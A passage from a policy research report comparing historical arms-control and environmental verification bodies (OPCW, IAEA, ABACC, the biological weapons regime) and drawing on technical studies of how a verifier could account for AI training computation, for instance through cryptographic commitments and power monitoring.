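The British trials helped negotiators with the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Officials found that a host could admit inspectors and still protect unrelated secrets through techniques later called *managed access*. Staff could cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, and inspectors could pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. Negotiators wrote these techniques into the convention. José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, later said in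 the organization's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997) that protecting confidential information had made such an intrusive system acceptable.

These trials are better evidence for early practical work than the missile sensor is, because officials ran them before the treaty's terms were final and the results changed those terms. But the trials didn't create the wish for a treaty. The OPCW fact sheet attributes the progress of the talks to better relations between the superpowers, the Iraqi chemical attack on the town of Halabja in 1988, fears of chemical warfare during the Gulf War, and an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

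#### Four more years of preparation

The convention could not take effect until 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came from Hungary on 31 October 1996. By then governments had already set up a preparatory commission, which first met in The Hague in February 1993. Over 16 sessions it equipped a laboratory, designed a training scheme for inspectors, recruited trainees and drafted rules for handling confidential information. The signatories of the test-ban treaty set up their own preparatory commission three years after this one.

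When the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, most of an inspectorate already existed. At their first conference in May, the parties approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the preparatory commission had already taken, according to Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. He reports that the staff included 138 inspectors. They began their first inspection on 1 June, at an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons.

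Inspections then proceeded quickly. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) lists 125 inspections in 22 countries by the end of 1997. More than three-quarters of the inspectors' working days that year were in the United States, the only party then destroying its weapons. By the OPCW's count, the total had reached about 1,300 inspections in 51 countries by the end of 2002.

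#### What the planners got wrong

Some problems appeared only once governments had obligations. The planners had assumed that three states would declare chemical weapons: the United States, Russia and one other. By December 1997 eight states had declared either weapons or a past ability to make them, and Russia had not yet joined. Several of the eight had only old production plants, so the error was smaller than it sounds. But the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, listed India and probably South Korea as possessors alongside the United States. Both had not disclosed their stocks until the convention required it. Practice inspections at volunteers' sites would not have revealed those weapons to the inspectorate.

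Many governments were also slow to report. Only 31 of the 87 original parties sent their declarations within the required 30 days, and 32 parties had still not sent theirs by the end of the year. Many of the declarations were incomplete. The OPCW's new electronic filing system was not ready to hold secret documents, so staff had to process everything on paper. More preparation might have fixed the filing system but could not have made governments report on time.

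The parties had waited about a month for the first inspection, but the ban on using chemical weapons was much older. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had forbidden their use in war but not their possession, and provided for no inspectors. When Iraq attacked Iranian troops with gas in the 1980s, the UN Secretary-General sent experts to investigate. They confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons but had no power to stop it.

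#### National laboratories with an international job

When OPCW inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two *designated laboratories* must examine it. These are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved for the work. To qualify, a laboratory needs formal accreditation and good results in regular proficiency tests, in which it receives samples without being told what is in them. It must find the relevant chemicals without reporting any that are absent. A laboratory that does badly can lose its designation.

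The Finnish project therefore became part of the international system while remaining Finnish. VERIFIN's *Verification Laboratory* dates its accreditation to 1996, a year before the convention took effect. *Finland and arms control* (2013), a speech for the project's 40th anniversary, describes its other work for the OPCW, including training inspectors and helping to build a shared database for identifying chemicals. Since 1990, the institute has trained more than 900 chemists from developing countries. Designated laboratories analyzed the samples that inspectors collected in Syria.

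This arrangement suggests how AI safety institutes could take part in verification while remaining national bodies. Other governments accept a Finnish laboratory's result without having to trust Finland, because the laboratory has passed blind tests and another country's laboratory has examined the same sample. The system would be harder to copy for AI, because the organisers of a chemical proficiency test know exactly what they put in the sample, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do. Test organisers could plant a known flaw in a model and see which institutes found it, but passing would be weaker evidence of an institute's ability to find flaws that nobody had planted.

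### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s, military governments in Argentina and Brazil each began secret work on enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Each worried about what the other might be building.

Argentina and Brazil became less suspicious of each other in stages. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both had military rulers. From 1985, their civilian presidents issued a series of joint declarations and began to open their most sensitive plants to each other. Brazil's president, José Sarney, visited the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, visited the Brazilian one at Aramar in 1988, according to a chronology by NTI, an American nuclear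 security organisation.

The presidential visits mattered because they made it normal to admit the other side, although a president on a tour can't tell whether any uranium is missing. A joint committee did more detailed work, meeting every 120 days, alternately in each country, to exchange technical information. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that the experts' ideas spread through these meetings and built political support for mutual inspections. That resembles the process Haas describes, although both civilian governments also had their own reasons to want more control over programmes that their armed forces had started.

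In November 1990, Presidents Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material, with each country inspecting the other's plants. According to the Wilson Center, they did this by political declaration, eight months before they signed a treaty. In the treaty, signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991, both countries renounced nuclear weapons and created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system. The treaty took effect that December, and ABACC says it opened its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and carried out its first inspections in 1991 and 1992. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

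The treaty created the agency, but the agency took over an accounting system that Argentina and Brazil had already adopted. Much of the method was older, because the two governments could borrow from three decades of safeguards work at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Argentina and Brazil waited at most about a year between the start of their treaty and ABACC's first inspections. In the meantime they had the arrangements of 1990, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was already inspecting some plants under older agreements. Other governments waited longer for assurance about whatever those older agreements did not cover. The two states, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed a joint safeguards agreement on 13 December 1991 (reproduced in Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991),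 but it did not enter into force until 1994.

Two pairs of presidents had spent six years dealing with the political challenge by the time ABACC existed. ABACC's main contribution was to make their understanding last, since later governments could rely on regular inspections instead of good relations between particular leaders. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has called ABACC "a technical solution to a political challenge", according to the IAEA, but this description probably gives the technical part too much credit.

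### Fifty-one years without a verifier

Diplomats took up chemical and biological weapons together in 1968 but soon separated them because a biological treaty looked easier to conclude. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners doubted their usefulness. Governments were therefore willing to accept a ban that nobody could check. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. A party that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

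The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

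Governments have tried several substitutes for a verifier. Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly reports about their laboratories, but many do not send them and nobody checks those that arrive. American, British and Russian officials visited some of one another's sites in the early 1990s, until disputes over access to military laboratories ended the visits. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack. That leaves national intelligence agencies as the main way to detect a secret programme, and they could not settle what caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak for more than a decade.

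#### The expert study and the failed protocol

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some, such as satellite imagery and surveys of published research, could be carried out from a distance. For others, inspectors would have to visit a site to interview staff, take samples or install instruments. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost and how it might affect commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful.

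VEREX had much less to work with than the seismologists or the Finnish chemists. It assessed most of the measures on paper in under two years. A few governments held trial inspections at vaccine and pharmaceutical plants, but nobody tested a whole system in many countries, which the seismologists had done three times.

Compliance was also harder to verify, since under the convention it depends almost entirely on purpose. The CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the ban covers all relevant materials and technologies unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A laboratory can also destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a tiny sample. The Finnish chemists had worked out how to identify nerve gas, but correctly identifying an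 organism would often not settle whether anyone had broken the rules.

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a legally binding protocol that would add declarations, visits, investigations and a new organisation. Their first combined text, in June 1997, had wording for only two of more than twenty planned articles. They had a nearly complete draft by July 2001, when the United States rejected it. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger the secrets of companies and defensive research programmes. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, they thought inspections would reveal too little about violations while exposing too much unrelated information.

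It's hard to say how much of this was due to the inspection methods. Biological inspections were unreliable, so the American objections had some merit. But most other governments were ready to continue the talks, and the new administration of George W. Bush was sceptical of arms control treaties in general. Better trials might have answered some of the objections without changing the American decision.

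#### Where the talks stand in 2026

The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its members agree that the 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. But in February 2026 delegates disagreed about whether the new group should consider "possible legally-binding measures". The United States also wanted verification to focus on the convention's first two articles, while many others wanted it to cover more. Those articles ban parties from developing or holding biological weapons and require them to destroy any stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

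By the end of August, delegates had settled 93.5 per cent of the text of their report, either formally or in private meetings, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because they must adopt the whole report by consensus and have left some of the hardest disputes until last. Their final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if they fail. If they succeed, they will have a plan for more talks on verification but will not have created a verifier.

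Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, defends the convention's record. Many people had feared that biological weapons would spread widely, but they did not in the half-century after the convention took effect, and he gives it a major share of the credit. The unverified ban may well have discouraged governments that had little interest in such weapons anyway, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which had the world's largest programme. A similar record would be a poor result for an AI agreement, where the main worry is that one of the leading powers will cheat while the others hold back.

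### Do the methods have to come first?

| Treaty | Methods and trials before signature | Wait between entry into force and first inspections | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Very few inspections, but missiles were easy to count and measure | 1 month | Declared inventories and satellites |
| Argentine-Brazilian agreement, 1991 | Mutual visits, a shared accounting system and methods borrowed from international safeguards | About a year at most | The 1990 arrangements and older inspection agreements |
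| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Twenty years of research, laboratory comparisons and trial inspections | 1 month | National declarations and intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost none | More than 51 years so far | Voluntary reports, complaints to the UN and national intelligence |

The pattern fits the claim that signing a treaty first works only after earlier technical work, but the missile treaty is a partial exception. Its inspectors did most of their practising between signature and entry into force. This was safe because the remaining problems were mostly practical, such as transport and training, and a large military could solve them in a few months. Chemists could not have done twenty years of work on identifying nerve agents in that time. Governments can therefore sign first if they know what kind of problem remains and delay the treaty's entry into force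 until they have solved it.

Missiles are much easier to see than microbes, which may explain both why missile inspectors had good methods and why governments agreed to use them. If that explains most of the difference, starting earlier on biological methods would have achieved less than the chemical case suggests. The effect of goodwill is also hard to separate out, because all three successful inspectorates came from agreements signed between 1987 and 1993, when the Cold War was ending and Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule.

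Chemical and biological weapons make the most useful comparison because the same diplomats began discussing both in the same year. They negotiated over chemical weapons for 24 years and created an inspectorate, but they signed the biological weapons convention in 1972 without one. Insisting on verification might have delayed the biological ban until the 1990s or prevented it altogether. But by signing early, they gave up the chance to demand inspections as part of the original bargain. Governments content with the convention had no need to concede more, and because the parties now work by consensus, any one of them can block a verifier.

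## Comparisons across many agreements

A pattern across four treaties could be a coincidence. Researchers have coded the contents of hundreds of agreements, and their datasets show fairly clearly under what conditions states hand inspection to an international body. But none of the datasets described here appears to record whether the body or the binding limit came first, so the cases already discussed are still the main evidence on that question.

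### The Uppsala figures

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, hosted by Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026 the centre gave about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students two days to search its data for lessons for AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) followed in June with an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a body that the treaty creates, or an existing organisation.

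The result depends heavily on the number of parties. Institutional inspectors, from either a new or an existing organisation, account for 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent in bilateral ones. Two states need one inspection relationship, but twenty states inspecting one another would need 190, and 190 states would need almost 18,000. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

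The comparison counts mechanisms rather than treaties, so a treaty with several kinds of inspection is counted several times. The average is three. The 47.4 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors. The comparison also leaves out most arms control agreements, since the whole database contains 128 (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements instead of 33. The parties ran 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Their percentages imply that, of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, the parties ran 20, bodies created by the treaties ran 10 and existing bodies ran 8.

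Those eight are the closest the Uppsala data come to a count of cases where the verifying body came first, but they are probably not eight separate successes. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and also under regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from places such as Latin America and Africa, so many of the eight may involve one organisation that governments kept reusing. That would mean a working inspectorate makes later treaties easier to verify, even if few inspectorates reach that position.

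Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. Their examples include the Agency's cameras and seals and the test-ban monitoring network. The ratio must be based on small numbers, because only 21 of the 99 mechanisms are institutional. If 9 of those 21 used remote monitoring and 4 of the other 78 did, for example, the ratio would be 8.4, and one more case among the 78 would lower it to 6.7. Bilateral treaties also have a substitute in the states' own satellites and other national technical means. All ten clauses in which states promise not to interfere with these come from bilateral treaties.

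*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements on how intensively they verify compliance. It used six variables, such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The variables did not include whether the verifying institution was founded before the agreement.

### A random sample of treaties

Arms control may be unusual, so a wider sample is a helpful check. In a draft paper, *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) analysed 235 agreements drawn at random from the UN's published treaty series. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and each agreement is counted as a single unit. They found some system for monitoring compliance in 134 agreements (57 per cent), including eight of the nine on disarmament.

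Their coders recorded separately whether an agreement gave monitoring to a body it created and whether it gave monitoring to an existing organisation. Some agreements did both.

| Type of agreement | Monitored by a new body | Monitored by an existing organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 4% | 6% |
| Environment | 23% | 19% |
| Human rights | 31% | 36% |
| Disarmament | 33% | 56% |
| Other security | 3% | 13% |

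States used an existing organisation more often than a new body in every field except the environment. This is the closest the quantitative literature comes to measuring founding order, but the measure is loose because an organisation counts as existing even if it had never worked on the subject. The disarmament percentages describe only nine agreements, so they stand for three new bodies and five existing organisations. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016), a later version of this work, reports that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements involve intergovernmental organisations in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The average agreement in the sample does not create an intergovernmental body.

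Koremenos and Raustiala also tested why states include monitoring. The strongest factor was uncertainty about whether partners were complying. For an otherwise average agreement, this raised the predicted probability of monitoring from 44 to 92 per cent, or from 47 to 85 per cent if states also had other reasons to worry about cheating. But their model classified only 59.5 per cent of agreements correctly, compared with 57 per cent for guessing "monitored" every time. Uncertainty is clearly associated with monitoring, but most of the variation has other causes.

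The number of parties had a small positive effect that fell just short of statistical significance, and it seems to matter more for who does the work. Koremenos (2008, *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*) found that states hand more tasks to outside bodies as the parties become more numerous and more diverse, which agrees with the Uppsala result. A worldwide AI agreement would probably use an institution of some kind, whether the institution or the agreement came first.

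### The cases side by side

The table shows the gap in years between the start of each body in the previous sections and the first binding limit. A body starts in the year it first did technical work, not counting earlier research by a single country. For the test ban, the count starts with the Group of Scientific Experts, because the treaty's preparatory commission took over the group's design. The limit dates from the year states signed or adopted the first agreement that legally restricted the conduct in question, so a framework convention without such a restriction does not count. The gap is positive if the body came first.

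The number of parties is a rounded count of the states bound by the limit today or, if the limit has ended, when it ended. For the climate case, it includes only the industrial countries whose emissions the Kyoto Protocol limited. The entry for rival powers is "yes" if all the main rivals in the matter accepted the limit, and "partly" if an important one stayed out, did not ratify or was exempt.

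| Body | Began work | Binding limit | Gap in years | Legal basis of the body | Parties | Rival powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | 1968 | +11 | Its own Statute | About 190 | Partly | Inspects worldwide, but missed Iraq's secret programme |
| Group of Scientific Experts (test ban) | 1976 | 1996 | +20 | Mandate from a negotiating forum | About 180 | Partly | Network works, treaty not in force |
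| EMEP (air pollution) | 1977 | 1985 | +8 | Programme of a UN regional commission | About 25 | Partly | Parties met the target |
| Ozone committee (assessment only) | 1977 | 1987 | +10 | UNEP decision | Nearly all states | Yes | CFC production largely ended, new panels replaced the committee |
| Climate panel (assessment only) | 1988 | 1997 | +9 | Decision of two UN bodies | About 40 | Partly | World emissions kept rising |
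| American and Soviet missile inspectors | 1988 | 1987 | −1 | The treaty | 2 | Yes | Missiles destroyed, treaty ended in 2019 |
| ABACC (Argentina and Brazil) | 1992 | 1991 | −1 | The treaty | 2 | Yes | Still inspecting |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | 1997 | 1993 | −4 | The treaty | About 190 | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some hidden |
| None (biological weapons) | None | 1972 | None | None | About 190 | Yes | Soviet Union secretly broke the ban |
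| None (partial test ban) | None | 1963 | None | None | About 125 | Partly | Parties stopped testing in the atmosphere |

In the five cases where the body came first, a binding limit followed 8 to 20 years later. A similar gap after 2023, when the oldest AI safety institutes were founded, would put a binding AI limit between 2031 and 2043. That is slow for a technology that changes within months, but the earlier gaps don't determine how long this one will be.

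Neither order has a clearly better record. Of the five cases where the verifying body came first, three (nuclear safeguards, sulphur and ozone) led to limits that broadly worked. Of the five where the treaty came first, four did, all except biological weapons. If the test-ban treaty counted as a success because its network detects explosions, both groups would have four successes.

The results are also sensitive to the coding rules. If the Finnish laboratory research counted as the start of the chemical weapons body, the gap would change from −4 to +20 years. The joint committee of Argentine and Brazilian experts is another borderline case, and counting it would move ABACC into the body-first group. Both changes make sense if the comparison is about when the methods were ready, but not if it is about when an institution had standing with other governments.

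### What differs besides the order

All three environmental cases are body-first, and all five treaty-first cases concern weapons, so a simple comparison of the two orders is partly a comparison of environmental agreements with arms control agreements. Only two of the arms control cases are body-first, and the treaty in one of them has never entered into force.

The number of parties also distorts the comparison. The two inspectorates that were set up fastest, one for the missile treaty and one for Argentina and Brazil, each served only two states. Without them, the only treaty-first case left with an inspectorate is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took far longer to prepare. An AI agreement between only the United States and China might resemble the missile treaty in this respect, but a global one would not.

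It also matters how easily others can see or count what a treaty limits. Koremenos and Raustiala place conduct on a scale from public to secret. States can monitor public conduct, such as an above-ground nuclear test, themselves. Conduct in the middle of the scale is noticed by its victims, who can report it. Secret conduct, such as running a chemical weapons plant, probably takes regular inspections to uncover. This scale explains the two treaties without a verifier better than founding order does. States could see whether others were testing in the atmosphere, and that ban held among its parties, but they could not see inside Soviet biological laboratories. A secret training run would be closer to the laboratory case, unless the data centre were large enough to attract attention.

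Great-power interest may be the most important difference, and it is the hardest to code. The superpowers' fear of nuclear proliferation, American companies' interest in CFC limits and the cost of cutting carbon emissions may all have mattered more than whether a technical body already existed. The Alva Myrdal Centre analysis concludes from its own data that the main constraint is domestic politics and whether anyone at home will pay to keep an agreement.

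#### The missing failures

The table includes a body-first case only if it eventually got a binding limit. If governments had founded 20 technical bodies and only 5 were later followed by a treaty, a researcher who studied just those 5 would see a success rate of 100 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent. The same selection biases the waiting times. A body still without a binding limit after 30 years is not in the table, so the range of 8 to 20 years is too optimistic.

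Two of the missing cases, the 1958 experts' conference and the VEREX group, did technical work for negotiations that then failed. Both groups were temporary, but adding them would lower the share of technical groups whose work was followed by an agreed limit from five out of five to five out of seven. The forum on forests that Dimitrov studied is another missing case of an institution without a treaty, though it was never meant to verify anything.

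The bias also affects "treaty first". Talks that failed because nobody could check compliance leave no treaty to study, and the Uppsala comparison excludes agreements with no compliance mechanism. A better test would start from every limit that governments seriously proposed, then record whether a technical body already existed and whether an agreement followed. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps) lists all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect, and could serve as a starting point. Someone would still have to add the founding dates of the technical bodies.

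These ten cases can show that both orders are possible and help explain how particular bodies gained or lost influence. Any stronger claim has to come from the details of the individual histories, because so few cases with this many differences between them cannot establish that either order causes success or failure.

### When governments refuse the inspectors

The table records founding and broad outcomes, but a verifier faces its hardest test when a state stops cooperating. Iran and Syria have tested the two best-known inspectorates, one of which came before its binding agreement and the other after.

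#### Iran

In the 2000s, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations and reported the country to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear programme and much more intrusive inspection (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later restricted the Agency's access to its monitoring equipment, and according to Crisis Group, the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that inspectors were losing their continuous record of the programme.

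Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

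Five months after the 2025 strikes, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began in February 2026, and access has since shrunk. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. They have not entered the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes, and they cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026).

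Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador answered that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim (Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The argument is self-serving, but the fear behind it is the one in Coe and Vaynman's model. A state that expects another attack has a reason to hide the location of what is left, even from an honest inspector.

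In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out that hardly anyone doubted the Agency's main conclusions about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway. He also distinguishes large-scale enrichment, which inspectors can measure, from a decision to build a weapon, on which American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed. He expects similar gaps with AI. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

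#### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Russian and American pressure and the threat of air strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). The OPCW had to report every month on the weapons' elimination and was still doing so in May 2026 (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

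The OPCW's staff had concluded by 2014 that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, but they could not force Bashar al-Assad's government to correct it. Wasil describes how the members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have not used such powers against a violator with a great-power patron. Chennery and colleagues report that 9 of the 13 treaty provisions for challenge verification in the Uppsala data assign the work to institutional bodies, but this count does not show whether anyone has invoked the provisions.

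Access improved only after Assad fell and a new government cooperated. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations said some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the finds confirmed the organization's assessment since 2014 that the old government had withheld information, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. By September Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

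The inspectors had been right for twelve years, and because they persisted, the new government had a list of questions to answer. But they could confirm their suspicions only because the bombs were still there. If a government hid a training run for twelve years, the model would already have done whatever the agreement was meant to prevent.

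## Technical studies of what an AI verifier would have to do

A training run lasts a few months, and afterwards the chips go on to other work, so an AI verifier would have to collect much of its evidence during the run. The evidence it needs depends on what states have promised. If they agree to report every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), the verifier would have to know how much computation went into each run. It would need nearly the same evidence to verify a ban on runs of that size.

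An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run at the threshold would therefore take 100,000 of these chips about 29 days, or 10,000 of them more than nine months.

### Following one promise through

For each large run, the developer would declare where and when it took place, how many chips it used and how many operations they performed. The state would also have to list its data centres and the chips in them, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the list of runs was complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, divides the verifier's job into four parts. The table applies them to the sample promise.

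| What the verifier must establish | Evidence that could help | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| The reported run used the stated amount of computation | Saved training records, with samples rerun on other chips | The developer's code, data and partly trained models |
| Declared data centres did no other large training | Power and network measurements, chip logs, inspections | Instruments in or beside the data centres |
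| No undeclared site holds enough chips to matter | Sales records, satellite images, whistleblowers, intelligence | Chipmakers' records, and sources outside the state's control |
| The model has the abilities the developer reports | Tests of the model | The model itself |

The sample promise does not depend on the last row. Suppose inspectors test a model and find that it performs like older models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer may have hidden a large run, or it may have found a better algorithm and stayed below the threshold. A surprisingly good score might give inspectors a reason to ask for training records, but they couldn't determine from the score how much computation the developer used.

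Even to check a promise about a model's abilities, the verifier would need to show that it had tested the model the developer was running.

### Checking the declared data centres

A developer could support its figures for a declared training run by saving copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. The verifier would choose a few intervals at random and have them rerun on other chips. If each rerun produced nearly the same model the developer had saved, the training probably happened as described.

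Developers won't hand a rival government their code, so the rerun has to keep it secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) described a way to do this. During training, equipment at the data centre would produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings calculated from the code and data. A string does not reveal the file behind it, but anyone who later has the file can recalculate the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The developer would then take the files to a neutral data centre that the rival states had built and guarded together. Computers there would rerun the samples and report only whether they matched.

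Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to produce such strings for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. They also show why the verifier could manage with a modest number of checks. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

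With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, however many records there were. If the operator had falsified 5 per cent, 64 checks would give the same chance. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They assume that someone is guarding the building, so that no data can leave by another route.

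#### Accounting for the rest of the computation

Even if the reported runs are accurate, the same data centre may also have done an unreported one. The verifier can make this less likely by accounting for as much of the site's computation as possible. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for roughly 13 runs at the threshold. If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of that, the remainder is about 6 × 10²⁵, too little for a run above the threshold.

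The remainders from ten such sites would add up to about six runs at the threshold. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can spread one run over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, the verifier would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the computation at all ten sites.

Much of this computation is *inference*, running finished models for users. If instruments could show that a group of chips did only inference, the verifier would not have to trace every operation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial so far. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned what permitted work looked like, including inference and idle time, and flagged anything different. In tests on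 a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive, but frontier developers train models thousands of times larger than Kimpson's on many chips at once. False alarms would also become a problem, because at one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, however, which is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate. The method also needs an honest recording of the permitted work, made on the operator's own hardware, so inspectors would need access to the chips at the start and would have to be sure what was running on them.

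A power meter on the whole building would be much less intrusive. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to find this rhythm in simulated data. The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a verifier that checked a site every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day, which inspectors could probably handle. But other work with a similar cycle would also trigger an alarm, and the researchers had no measurements from a real training facility.

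Engineers are now preparing a broader trial at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, with 16 H100s between them, fitted with instruments meant to show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat the system with attacks that the company cannot review beforehand. There are no results yet, but they will be public even if they are bad.

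Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. At the site with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error over a year would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a whole run at the threshold. A verifier would therefore need other evidence to support power readings of that accuracy. The company itself warns that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

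### Finding the undeclared ones

A state can show inspectors a data centre to prove that it exists, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same difficulty with Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

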